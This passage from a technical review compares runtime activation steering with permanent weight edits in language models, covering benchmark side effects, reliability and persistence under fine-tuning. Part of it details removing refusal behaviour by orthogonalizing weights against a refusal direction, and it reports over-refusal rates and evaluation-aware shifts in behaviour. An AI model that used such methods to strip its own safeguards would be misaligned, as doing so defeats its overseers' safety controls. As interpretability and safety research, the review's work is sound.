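| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On the first three tests, the changes are small and go in both directions, but on TruthfulQA all five scores fell. Only Yi 34B and Qwen 7B had any score outside the 99% confidence interval around the original model's score. Each fall on TruthfulQA could be noise by itself, but five out of five would be unlikely if rises and falls were equally probable.

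Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to what chat models refuse to discuss. Some of the drop in TruthfulQA scores may therefore come from the intended change in refusals. The drop is still an unwanted side effect for anyone who wanted to change refusals without affecting truthfulness.

These figures apply equally to the ablation hook. Arditi and colleagues also found that ablation worsened the models' text prediction less than adding a vector did. That result compares ablation with addition, not a runtime hook with a weight edit. Ablation may do less damage because it barely changes activations that have little component along the direction, whereas adding a constant vector shifts those activations as much as any others.

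The models in this test are now two or more generations old, and none of them reasons at length before answering. Only GSM8K requires a written solution, usually a short one. Marshall and colleagues later found that plain ablation ruined the output of Hermes Eagle, a recurrent model. The small losses in 2024 are good evidence about those transformers and that direction, but they don't show that orthogonalization generally does little damage.

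### How reliable runtime steering is

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses one steering strength per method, set on held-out questions, for all later tests, because an engineer who runs a steered model for the public can't retune the vector for every prompt. It covers eight behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and refusal, and measures the probability of the answer that matches the target behaviour.

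All the methods add a constant vector at one layer but find it in different ways. CAA takes a difference of means. Inference-time intervention (ITI) trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. PCA, or principal component analysis, uses the line along which the differences between paired activations vary most. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the cost in accuracy depended heavily on the choice, as these changes in percentage points show:

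| Method | RACE (reading) | MMLU | OpenBookQA (science) | GLUE (language) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.3 | +0.1 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| ITI | −9.6 | −5.3 | −5.4 | +0.4 |
| PCA | −20.4 | −14.4 | −16.3 | +3.6 |

PCA reduced capability the most, but it didn't have a stronger steering effect. On the hallucination questions, the average probability of the target answer was 0.59 without steering, 0.78 with CAA, 0.83 with ITI and 0.36 with PCA. In the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, no method lowered scores by more than 4.1 points on any of the four tests.

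On the refusal questions, CAA and ITI both raised the probability of the target answer in Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.65 to 0.77, at the same layer. Average accuracy on the ability tests rose by 1.5 points with CAA and fell by 11.3 with ITI. Both methods use hooks to add a constant vector, so the form of the intervention can't explain the gap of almost 13 points. Ding and colleagues suggest that ITI reduces accuracy more because its vector overlaps more with directions that general ability depends on. However, the overlaps they measured are close (0.086 and 0.078), and the size of the added vector may matter as much.

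They also set three tests for each method. To pass the control test, a method had to raise the average probability of the target answer by at least 0.15, to at least 0.70. To pass the ability test, it could lose no more than two points on the ability benchmarks. To pass the robustness test, it had to keep at least 80% of its target probability under the worst of several altered prompts. They tested CAA and ITI on refusal in four models. Neither method passed the control test in any model. CAA passed the ability test in all four models and ITI in none. Only CAA in Gemma 7B passed the robustness test.

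These verdicts are harsher than the data justify. Llama-2-7B-Chat started at 0.65, so it had to reach 0.80 to pass, and CAA's 0.77 counted as a failure. The altered prompts included questions encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. Under this encoding, every probability on the refusal questions fell to between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two answers would give, so the models may have failed to read the questions. Gemma passed with a probability of 0.48 because CAA had only reached 0.58 on the normal questions, which left little room for a drop.

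The milder prompt changes are better evidence that steering is unreliable. Telling Llama-2-7B-Chat that an AI governance body was assessing it reduced the target probability under CAA from 0.78 to 0.67 for hallucination. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the same framing raised the target probability for refusal from 0.75 to 0.86. A developer who tuned the steering strength without this framing would have misjudged the effect in both cases.

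Moving a steering vector into a bias wouldn't make it more reliable, because the bias would add the same vector to the same activations. Braun tested CAA on 36 sets of two-choice questions and found that it worked better when the differences between pairs of activations pointed in similar directions, and when the vector clearly separated examples with and without the behaviour. He concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction represents the behaviour well.

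Results on a benchmark of concepts also depend on the choice of direction. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines steered models better than sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebutted this finding. It used supervision to select and label the autoencoder's directions, and steering with them then performed nearly as well as LoRA on the same benchmark.

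A low fluency score on such a benchmark may partly reflect the examples a method learned from. *AxBench* generates answers containing a concept by prompting a model to convey the concept even if the text as a whole isn't fully coherent. A method that learns from these answers may pick up some of their incoherence, whether it changes weights or activations.

### How Steer2Edit chooses what to edit

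Sun and colleagues propose that a steering vector is more useful for finding the relevant weights than for adding to activations. Their method, Steer2Edit, changes only the parts of the network whose output already points in roughly the same direction as the vector or the opposite direction.

They first compute a difference-of-means vector v for every attention block and every MLP block, from the block's outputs on responses that do and don't show the behaviour. Each block's output is a sum of contributions. In an attention block, every attention head contributes, and in an MLP block, every neuron does. Contributor i receives an input hᵢ and writes Wᵢhᵢ, where Wᵢ is its own share of the block's output matrix. For a neuron, that share is a single column. The edit adds a rank-one matrix:

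ΔWᵢ = λᵢ v̂ k̂ᵢᵀ, where v̂ = v/‖v‖ and k̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀv / ‖Wᵢᵀv‖.

Because v̂ is on the left, the edit can change the output only along the steering vector. The vector k̂ᵢ determines which inputs trigger the change. Sun and colleagues choose k̂ᵢ so that the change is large when the contributor already writes strongly along v̂ and zero when it writes nothing along v̂.

The strength λᵢ depends on a score gᵢ, the cosine similarity between v and the contributor's output on its average input:

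λᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · max(|gᵢ| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)).

The setting ρ limits the overall size of the edit, and α controls how many contributors the edit leaves unchanged. The formula needs no training because it is the exact solution to a small optimization problem, which rewards alignment with the vector and penalizes both the number and the size of the changes.

Suppose three heads have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and −0.6, with ρ = 0.8 and α = 0.5. The threshold ρα and the divisor are both 0.4, so the strengths are 0.75, 0 and −0.5. Steer2Edit strengthens the first head, which writes along the vector, leaves the second unchanged because its score is below the threshold, and weakens the third, which writes against the vector. Each change shifts the average output towards the behaviour.

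Let v̂ be the brevity direction (0.6, 0.8), and let the first head's matrix be the identity. On the input (2, 1), the head's output has a component of 2 along v̂. The edit adds 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 along v̂, so the output becomes (2.9, 2.2). On the input (4, −3), the component is zero, and the edit changes nothing.

Substituting k̂ᵢ into the formula gives ΔWᵢ = (λᵢ/‖Wᵢᵀv̂‖) v̂v̂ᵀWᵢ. This is the amplification edit that Glass and colleagues use, W + λr rᵀW, except that it chooses a separate strength for each head and neuron.

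### What Steer2Edit gained and what it cost

Sun and colleagues tested the method by measuring refusal of harmful requests under attack in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, preference for true answers on TruthfulQA in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and reasoning length in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and OpenMath-Nemotron-7B. They tested ordinary ability with maths, programming and commonsense questions, and gave the reasoning models a similar set that included harder maths and science.

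Sun and colleagues compared the weight edit with three kinds of runtime steering: adding a vector to every block's output, CAA at one layer, and ODESteer, which adapts its step to the activation. At matched performance on ordinary tasks, they report that the edit achieved average gains over the strongest of the three of 17.2% in safety, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in reasoning length. In Mistral, CAA came close to the edit on safety but was much weaker on truthfulness and reasoning length.

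One of their checks compared the runtime hook and the weight edit at similar levels of a side effect instead of similar general ability. A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on refusal, so they also measured over-refusal, or how often Llama-2-7B-Chat refused borderline but harmless prompts. The unmodified model already refused 60.1% of them. With the hook, over-refusal rose to 65.8%, and the model refused 60.5% of the time under attack. With the edit, over-refusal rose to 66.4%, and refusals under attack reached 88.1%. The edit was clearly better at producing refusals under attack for a similar rise in over-refusal.

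The edit also reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's average accuracy on ordinary tasks from 35.5% to 28.0%. In the 70-billion-parameter version, it raised refusals under attack from 66.6% to 97.0%, but average accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%, and maths accuracy from 48.3% to 26.9%. A hook at moderate strength raised refusals to only 78.9% but kept accuracy at 48.1%. The hook would have been better for someone who needed only that increase in refusals, unless a weaker edit reduced accuracy less.

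The edit that shortens reasoning causes a similar loss on hard questions. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it cut MATH-500 solutions from 6,675 tokens to about 4,000 and kept accuracy at around 90%. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the edited model scored only 44.4%. A variant with a different input direction shortened the reasoning less and scored 67.5% on GPQA.

The loss in capability also depends on the labels used to build the vector. For truthfulness in Llama-3-8B, Sun and colleagues had one language model sort responses into truthful and hallucinated, and the resulting edit raised TruthfulQA accuracy from 40.3% to 53.1% while ordinary accuracy fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. When they repeated the procedure with labels from Claude Opus 4.6, TruthfulQA accuracy rose less, to 50.6%, but ordinary accuracy did not fall (66.3%).

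The runtime methods were also at a disadvantage in tuning. Steer2Edit's search began with 125 combinations of settings for each model and task, then refined the best region, and the method gave hundreds or thousands of heads and neurons their own strengths. CAA and ODESteer always acted at a single layer, a third of the way up the model. Sun and colleagues found that shortening the reasoning required small changes to MLP neurons across many layers, so steering at one layer was poorly suited to that task. Refusal and truthfulness depended mostly on a few attention heads.

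### Other weight changes with the same data

If making a change permanent were enough to keep its side effects small, other weight edits should have small side effects too. Sun and colleagues changed one part of their formula at a time and averaged the results over all six models. Scores in both columns range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Version of the weight edit | Target behaviour | Ordinary tasks |
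|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.786 | 0.544 |
| Input direction taken from the average activation | 0.761 | 0.406 |
| Input direction taken from the matrix's strongest singular direction | 0.589 | 0.592 |
| Scores not adjusted for output size | 0.413 | 0.094 |
| Top contributors chosen by a hard cut-off | 0.606 | 0.447 |
| All contributors edited | 0.350 | 0.217 |

All six versions change the weights permanently, yet their scores on ordinary tasks range from 0.094 to 0.592. The last row is the main evidence that selectivity matters. Editing every contributor (the dense edit) reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy on ordinary tasks to zero. In Llama-2-7B-Chat it also reduced refusals to almost zero, so it had broken the model rather than just exchanged ability for caution. The total change may have been too large, and a fairer test would have weakened the dense edit until its effect matched that of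 the selective one. In Gemma-2-2B, the dense edit scored about one point higher than the full method on both truthfulness and accuracy.

Training the weights did no better. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the responses showing the desired behaviour in the data they had used to compute the vectors. Full fine-tuning made the models refuse more requests, including harmless ones, and sharply reduced ordinary accuracy, especially in Mistral. It also improved truthfulness modestly, with some loss of accuracy, and shortened reasoning about as efficiently as the hooks. A rank-one LoRA barely changed any of the three behaviours.

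This comparison provides little evidence about fine-tuning at its best, because the datasets were small, the training used no examples of the unwanted behaviour, and the LoRA had rank one, the lowest possible. It does show that a permanent change can degrade the model as much as a runtime one, or more, when both start from the same limited data.

### Steering with a difference between weights

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, look for the direction of a behaviour among the weights themselves. They prompt a model to answer simple questions with a trait, such as sycophancy, and then with its opposite. They remove the prompts' instructions and train one copy of the model on each set of answers, using LoRA. If θ⁺ and θ⁻ are the resulting weights, the steering direction and the steered model are

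w = θ⁺ − θ⁻ and θ′ = θ + kw,

where θ is the original model and k sets the strength.

Subtracting one set of trained weights from the other cancels the changes that both training runs share. Suppose two of the model's weights start at (1, 1). Training on sycophantic answers moves them to (1.3, 1.2), and training on the opposite kind of answers moves them to (0.9, 1.2). The difference is (0.4, 0). The second number is zero because both runs changed that weight equally, perhaps because both datasets taught the same answer format.

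Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with persona vectors, a runtime method, on questions unlike those in the training data. Weight steering changed sycophancy more effectively, especially in the content of the model's answers rather than their tone. In tests of ethical choices, runtime steering towards "evil" answers carried over to multiple-choice questions less well than weight steering did. When the model reasoned first, runtime steering also produced more answers that contradicted the written reasoning.

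In another test, a model that had learned never to refuse grade-school maths problems had to refuse harmful requests written in the same style. The only available examples of refusal were responses to blatantly harmful requests. Weight steering worked, but runtime steering with the same data didn't. Mixing the refusals into the training data also generalized surprisingly well, so part of weight steering's advantage may come simply from training on examples.

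These results concern how far a behaviour generalizes and give much weaker evidence about side effects. Fierro and Roger checked general ability only with narrow multiple-choice tests and say broader testing is needed. Their main comparison also used only one runtime method. A reader posted an informal replication under their article, in which weight steering beat a prompt and five activation methods but lost to eight others. The reader had steered the weights at reduced strength and called the result fairly anecdotal.

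The advantage of a weight difference over a persona vector doesn't depend on making the change permanent. A weight difference can change what every layer reads and writes, differently for each input, while a persona vector adds the same amount everywhere. Anyone running the model could load the two LoRAs as separate files, subtract one from the other, and apply the result only to some requests. For those requests, the outputs would be the same as the merged model's.

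### Whether an equally selective hook does as well

Sun and colleagues compared their edit with two selective hooks, ITI and AUSteer, on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The version of ITI they tested adds vectors to the attention heads that best distinguish the two sets of responses. AUSteer picks individual units in the network and multiplies their activations.

| Method | Refusals under attack | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
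|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| ITI, 96 heads | 70.5% | 27.2% |
| ITI, 192 heads | 81.8% | 9.0% |
| AUSteer, 100 MLP units | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| AUSteer, 2,000 attention units | 87.5% | 16.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |

Steer2Edit has the best combination of the two scores, though AUSteer with 100 units kept more accuracy. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, the table doesn't isolate the value of editing weights, because the methods also differ in which parts of the network they change. AUSteer could itself be implemented as a weight edit, since multiplying a unit's activation by 6 at every token has the same effect as multiplying by 6 the column of weights that reads that unit.

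The reverse also holds: Steer2Edit could be a hook. All heads in an attention block share the same v̂, and so do all neurons in an MLP block. Their separate rank-one edits therefore add up to a single rank-one change to the block's output matrix, v̂cᵀ, where c lists λᵢk̂ᵢ for each contributor and is zero for those the method leaves alone. If z is the input to that matrix and o its output, a hook that returns

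o′ = o + v̂(cᵀz)

gives the same result as the edited weights on every prompt. An ordinary steering hook at the same place returns o + γv. Both push along the same direction, but the ordinary hook always adds the same amount, while the selective one adds an amount that depends on what the chosen heads or neurons are doing.

This algebra implies that a hook equivalent to Steer2Edit would match every score in the tables, apart from rounding, so none of the gain can come from storing the change in the weights. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) derives a similar identity for removal. Projecting a direction out of the input to one attention head's output matrix deletes exactly one term from that head's output. A hook that subtracts the same term would have the same effect on later layers, including any compensation for the loss.

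Choosing the right heads is harder than removing them. Khemais also shows that two common tests of a component's importance can disagree. Activation patching replaces the component's activation with its value on another input, while ablation removes it. Suppose a model answers "no" when a total is negative, and two heads each contribute −0.5, for a total of −1. On another input, each contributes +1. Patching that value into one head raises the total to +0.5 and flips the answer, so the head looks decisive. Ablating the head instead raises the total only to −0.5 and leaves the answer at "no", so the head looks unnecessary. An engineer could select too many heads with one test or too few with the other, whether they then remove the heads with a hook or an edit.

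A conditional hook, such as the one Lee and colleagues built, leaves the model's output identical to the original's on any prompt that doesn't trigger it. No weight edit matches that selectivity exactly. Suppose steering lowers accuracy by 10 points whenever it is on, and the condition wrongly fires on 3% of ordinary questions. The average loss on those questions is then 0.3 points, compared with 10 points for a weight edit that applies the same steering to every prompt.

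## What survives further fine-tuning

A runtime hook and a weight edit that reproduces it exactly give the same outputs until someone trains the model again. Further training can overwrite the edited matrix but leaves a steering vector stored in a separate file unchanged. Glass and colleagues, whose study will appear at EMNLP 2026, tested how vulnerable the weight edit is to further training.

### Two edits in five models

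Glass and colleagues made two edits to five open-weight chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, one that reduced refusals and one that shortened answers. For the refusal edit, they fully orthogonalized the three Llama models against the refusal direction. For refusal in the other two models and brevity in all five, they used a 200-trial search to choose the direction and a strength for each layer, aiming for a strong effect with little change to the model's output on ordinary prompts.

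They then trained all the weights of each edited model in one of two ways, for a total of 20 runs. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers, here 262,144 from the public dataset OpenOrca. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the model write its own answers and rewards those that a second network, the reward model, rates highly. The RLHF runs took about 420 steps on prompts from an Anthropic dataset.

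The training was meant to resemble what a customer would do for an ordinary purpose, without trying to undo anything. Both datasets still worked slightly against the refusal edit. About 260 of the OpenOrca answers (roughly 0.1%) are refusals. RLHF didn't train the models on written refusals, but the reward model gave harmful answers low scores. Few examples in either dataset work directly against short answers.

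Glass and colleagues measured refusal by having another language model judge how many of 100 harmful requests each model declined. They measured brevity as the average length of a model's answers to 300 prompts that asked for a very brief summary. The brevity results therefore describe the length of a model's answers when it is asked to be brief, not their usual length.

### How much of the behaviour remained

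The preservation score is the share of an edit's effect that remains after fine-tuning:

P = (original − fine-tuned) / (original − edited),

where each term is a refusal rate or an average length. A score of 1 means that the whole effect remains, and 0 means that the model behaves as it did before the edit. Scores above 1 or below 0 mean that fine-tuning went past one of these points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B refused 96% of the harmful requests originally, 1% after the edit and 51% after SFT. Its preservation is (0.96 − 0.51) / (0.96 − 0.01) = 0.47, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.57.

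| Model | Refusal edit, after SFT | Refusal edit, after RLHF | Brevity edit, after SFT | Brevity edit, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −0.04 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

Both edits survived RLHF almost intact. SFT removed 69% of the refusal edit's effect on average, and all of it in SOLAR. The mean brevity score after SFT was 0.73, but the three Llama models kept the whole effect and the other two lost most or all of it. Qwen's low score overstates the reversal because its answers were already short. The edit cut them from 30.8 tokens to 17.1, and SFT added back about 10. In SOLAR, the reversal was also large in absolute terms, from 72 tokens back up to 128.

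The preservation score compares the fine-tuned model with the model before any training, so it also includes changes that fine-tuning would have caused without an edit. Glass and colleagues ran some controls by training the unedited models in the same way. SFT raised these models' average refusal rate only from 0.90 to 0.94, so it doesn't simply make every model refuse more, but it raised SOLAR's from 0.60 to 0.79. The edited SOLAR ended at 0.62, 0.17 below its control. That gap is about 30% of the edit's original effect of 0.56, even though the preservation score is slightly negative.

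The same correction lowers the scores for brevity after RLHF. RLHF alone shortened the unedited models' answers from an average of 107.8 tokens to 95.9, while the edited models ended at 59.4. The remaining gap of 36.5 tokens is 77% of the original 47.1, so most of the brevity still came from the edit, but the uncorrected preservation score was 103%. Glass and colleagues report no such control for brevity after SFT, so SFT's own effect on answer length may partly explain the scores of 1.18 and 1.22 and SOLAR's return to long answers.

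### Whether opposing data explains the loss

Glass and colleagues think that an edit fades to the extent that training works against it. This fits the refusal results, since SFT trained the models to reproduce actual refusals, while RLHF opposed the edit only through its scores. It would also mean that about 260 examples among 262,144 were enough to undo two thirds of the edit. This is plausible because the models had learned to refuse before the edit and may have needed little training to recover that behavior.

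The experiment can't establish this explanation, though. SFT used different data from RLHF, a learning rate ten times as high, and more than twice as many steps. Any of these could account for the difference, and Glass and colleagues warn against treating it as a comparison of the two methods. They also didn't vary the share of refusals in the data, which would be the obvious test. SOLAR's brevity result fits the explanation poorly because the edit disappeared without much data that directly opposed it. Perhaps answers of ordinary length are enough opposition, but that wouldn't explain why the Llama models kept the edit after training on the same answers.

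### The edit stays while the behaviour returns

Fine-tuning might have restored refusals simply by reversing the edit. To find out, Glass and colleagues compared the matrices before the edit, after it and after fine-tuning. For a matrix W that writes to the residual stream, and a steering direction d, the row of numbers dᵀW gives how strongly each input to the matrix makes it write along d. Call this row the write pattern. Full orthogonalization sets it to zero. The recovery ratio measures how much of its length has returned:

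ρ = (‖dᵀW_ft‖ − ‖dᵀW_edit‖) / (‖dᵀW_orig‖ − ‖dᵀW_edit‖).

The subscripts stand for the fine-tuned, edited and original models. Over the 20 runs, ρ averaged 0.004 and never reached 0.02. After SFT, the refusal models had lost 69% of the edit's effect on behaviour, but only about 1% of the length of the write pattern had come back.

A pattern can regain its length without regaining its old shape, so Glass and colleagues also measured how much of the edit the training had reversed. If E = W_edit − W_orig is the edit and U = W_ft − W_edit is the change from fine-tuning, the reversed fraction is

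rev = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²,

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. It averaged 0.09%, with a maximum of 0.79%. The maximum came from the refusal edit in SOLAR after SFT, which was also the run where the behaviour returned most completely. Across all runs, however, the correlation between behavioural recovery and ρ was weak and not significant (r = 0.23, p = 0.32). Twenty runs are too few to rule out a modest link.

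Suppose a matrix takes two-component inputs and its original write pattern is (4, 3), which has length 5. Orthogonalization changes the pattern to (0, 0), and fine-tuning then adds (−0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The recovery ratio is 1/5 = 0.2. But the reversed fraction is zero, because the update is at right angles to the old pattern: 4 × (−0.6) + 3 × 0.8 = 0. The matrix writes along d again, but in response to different inputs. The input (4, 3) now produces 0 along d instead of the original 25, and the input (−3, 4) produces 5 instead of 0.

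The recovery ratio is even less sensitive for an amplified direction. If the edit doubles the pattern to (8, 6), the same update gives (7.4, 6.8), which has length 10.05 instead of 10, so ρ is −0.01. This may partly explain why ρ was much smaller for the brevity edits than for the refusal edits.

In the real models, the update along d averaged 1.2% of the original pattern's length, compared with 0.55% along random directions. Within each run, the update along d was about 2.9 times the random average, so training did act on the edited direction. However, random directions are a weak comparison, because training may well change any direction the model uses heavily more than it changes a random one.

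In the six runs with full orthogonalization, the cosine similarity between the update's pattern and the original one averaged 0.071, meaning the two were nearly perpendicular. The update's small size limits recovery in these runs more than its direction does, although Glass and colleagues attribute the low recovery to direction. When an edit has removed a pattern completely, an update 2% as long as the original can restore at most 2% of it, even if both point in exactly the same direction.

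It is less clear how the refusals came back. Glass and colleagues conclude that the models used other pathways around the edit, but they didn't trace any. They measured only the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks, not the matrices that read the stream. The later layers may have learned to produce refusals from other directions. Or the old direction may carry the behaviour again, since a small write pattern can produce a sizeable activation when the inputs along it are large, as with (−3, 4) in the example. Measuring the component along d in the fine-tuned models, or steering them along d again, would distinguish these explanations.

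### Whether LoRA is gentler

Glass and colleagues trained all the weights because they considered this the worst case for an edit. They expect the edited weights to persist under LoRA as well, but didn't test it. They are very likely right about the weights themselves, since a LoRA in a separate file leaves the edited matrix unchanged. The model's behaviour could still change, because the LoRA adds its own output to the matrix's output.

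The closest evidence comes from edits to facts. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) changed facts in several older models, fine-tuned the models on unrelated data and checked whether the new facts remained. The table shows how often the models gave the new answer after a method called MEMIT changed 100 facts and the models were then fine-tuned on commonsense questions.

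| Model | After the edit | Then LoRA | Then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 80.0% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |

In Llama 2, LoRA damaged the edits much less than full fine-tuning did, but in the other two models LoRA damaged them and full fine-tuning did not. So a developer can't assume that an edit will last just because the next person uses LoRA.

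The commonsense questions were unrelated to the edited facts, so an edit can fade without training examples that contradict it. Edited facts are more fragile than what a model learned in the ordinary way. In *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), models kept around 80% of their own knowledge through several kinds of later training but did worse on the edited facts. Edited facts may also be more fragile than a steered trait, because each depends on a narrow association rather than a direction that the model uses in many contexts.

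Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned only the layers of Llama 2 that held no edits. Success on 1,000 edited facts fell from 100% to 60%, even though the edited matrices couldn't have changed. When a model lost an edited fact, it didn't always return to its old answer. One edit changed the city where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. Showing that an edit is gone therefore doesn't show that the original model has been restored.

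### When a hook's vector goes stale

Fine-tuning doesn't remove a steering hook, but the hook's vector comes from the old model's activations and may work less well on the new model. If the best direction for a behaviour has shifted so that its cosine similarity with the old vector is 0.74, each unit of the old vector moves the activation only 0.74 units along the new direction. The developer can increase the steering strength to compensate, but this also increases the unwanted movement perpendicular to that direction.

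The scale of the activations can change as well. If they double in length, a vector of the same size has half the relative effect. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, allow for this by setting the strength as a fraction c of the average length μ of the activations in whichever model they steer:

h′ = h + cμ v/‖v‖.

In one study, researchers took persona vectors from OLMo-3-7B at many points in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and added them to the finished assistant. By then the model had also gone through SFT, direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Even vectors from the first 0.22% of pretraining could steer the finished assistant. These early vectors had a cosine similarity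 of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so a low similarity doesn't prove that an old vector has stopped working.

Later vectors generally had stronger effects, and the same vectors for evil and sycophancy had less effect after DPO than before it. In this case, a developer couldn't tell from a vector's direction alone that it had become weaker. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compare the steered assistant with an unsteered one, which shows that an old vector has an effect but not how much better a new one would do.

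### Old vectors against new ones

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, made that comparison with Llama-3.1-8B. They extracted vectors from the base model, which had only been pretrained, and from two assistants trained from it, an SFT version and the full instruct version. Adding or subtracting a truthfulness vector was meant to make a model call false statements true and true ones false. They scored the effect as a share of the largest possible shift in the model's probabilities. On five of six sets of statements, the base model's vector had a larger effect on the instruct model than the instruct model's own vector did. On the other set, its effect was no more than 0.03 lower.

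For refusal, by contrast, the base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the two assistants. When Du and colleagues added a vector to make the instruct model refuse harmless requests, the model's own vector produced refusals 100% of the time, the SFT version's 98% and the base model's only 8%. But when they instead removed a direction to reduce refusals, the SFT version's direction was clearly less effective than the instruct model's own. So after further training, a vector can still be good enough to add a behaviour but not to remove it.

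A vector probably keeps working if it represents something the model learned in pretraining, and stops working if later training builds the behaviour in a new way. Base models already distinguish true statements from false ones, but they only occasionally refuse requests. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a study of steering towards analogies, makes a similar distinction between two model families. It concludes that steering strengthens an existing pathway in Qwen, but in Gemma it strengthens a pathway that instruction training built.

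In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that a direction already present in a base model caused backtracking only after the model was trained to reason. Backtracking is when a reasoning model stops and tries another approach. They computed one vector from the activations of base Llama-3.1-8B and another from a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 and made the reasoning model backtrack about equally often, but neither made the base model backtrack.

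This is good evidence that representations carry over, but weaker evidence that a developer could prepare a vector in advance. Ward and colleagues computed both vectors from text that the reasoning model had written, which someone with only the base model would not have had. They also studied only one reasoning model.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) tested vectors trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems rather than computed from average activations. They trained a set for each model, with one vector at every layer, then moved the sets between related models. Their score is 0 for a model without vectors and 1 for a model with its own set. The table shows these results beside those of Du and colleagues, converted to the same scale.

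| What the vector does | Taken from | Used on | Old vector's effect (new vector = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips judgements of truth | Llama-3.1-8B base | SFT version | 1.02 |
| Flips judgements of truth | Llama-3.1-8B base | Instruct version | 1.03 |
| Causes refusal of harmless requests | Llama-3.1-8B base | SFT version | 0.85 |
| Causes refusal of harmless requests | Llama-3.1-8B base | Instruct version | 0.08 |
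| Improves maths | Qwen2.5-1.5B base | Instruct version | 0.94 |
| Improves maths | Qwen2.5-7B base | Instruct version | 0.55 |
| Improves maths | Llama-3.1-8B base | Instruct version | 0.74 |
| Improves maths | Qwen2.5-1.5B base | Maths version | 0.36 |
| Improves maths | Qwen2.5-7B base | Maths version | 0.32 |

The maths vectors lost most of their value in the models that had received further training in mathematics. This may be because that training changed the computations the vectors act on, but two pairs of models are too few to prove it. When Sinii and colleagues moved vectors from the 7-billion-parameter maths model to the instruct model of the same size, the instruct model did worse than with no vectors (a score of −0.34).

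Turning a base model into an assistant usually takes far more training than a customer's fine-tuning, so the amount of training probably makes these tests severe. But the tests are also easy in one way, because nobody designed the training to work against the vector.

### Whether hooks are the safer choice

Glass and colleagues advise developers to prefer runtime steering where possible, because they can recompute the vector after fine-tuning "without risk of degradation". Glass and colleagues didn't test this, and none of their runs used a hook. The refusal results from Du and colleagues partly support the advice. The base model's vector was stale in the instruct model, but a new vector computed from the instruct model caused refusals every time they added it.

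However, recomputing the vector works only if the behaviour still depends mainly on one direction. Glass and colleagues suspect that the refusals that returned in their edited models may no longer depend mainly on one. If so, a new vector would have little effect on those models, whether a developer added it with a hook or wrote it into the weights. Even when a new vector works, the developer needs suitable contrasting prompts and has to set the strength again and test the result.

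A better reason to prefer a hook may be that the developer can turn it off during fine-tuning. In the experiments with edited weights, every refusal in the training data conflicted with the edited model's behavior, so training had something to correct. An unedited model would already give most of those refusals a high probability, so training would put little pressure on it to develop a new way of producing them. The developer could then extract a new vector from the finished model and switch the hook on. No one has directly compared the two orders in these models, but the unedited controls are consistent with this explanation, since SFT barely changed their average refusal rate.

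This advantage disappears if the hook stays on during training. As with concept ablation fine-tuning, training could still lower the loss by using other directions, and the hook would then run on every forward pass with little effect.

Permanent edits can share this advantage with hooks. A developer who keeps the unedited weights can fine-tune those, extract a new direction and embed it afterwards. The difficulty arises when a developer passes on only the edited model. A customer who fine-tunes it has no unedited version to start from. The customer also can't recover the old direction in the usual way, because full orthogonalization leaves almost nothing along that direction in the difference between average activations.

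### Distilled steering and ReFT

The evidence is thinnest for steering distillation and ReFT, the two forms that depend on training. None of the studies of them discussed so far fine-tunes the finished model on a new task and measures the behaviour again. Blank and colleagues study how a steering vector gets into the weights, but not whether later training removes it. The Halt Vector eroded during its own training run, which shows that a distilled trait can fade under opposing pressure, but not how fast training on a new dataset would remove it.

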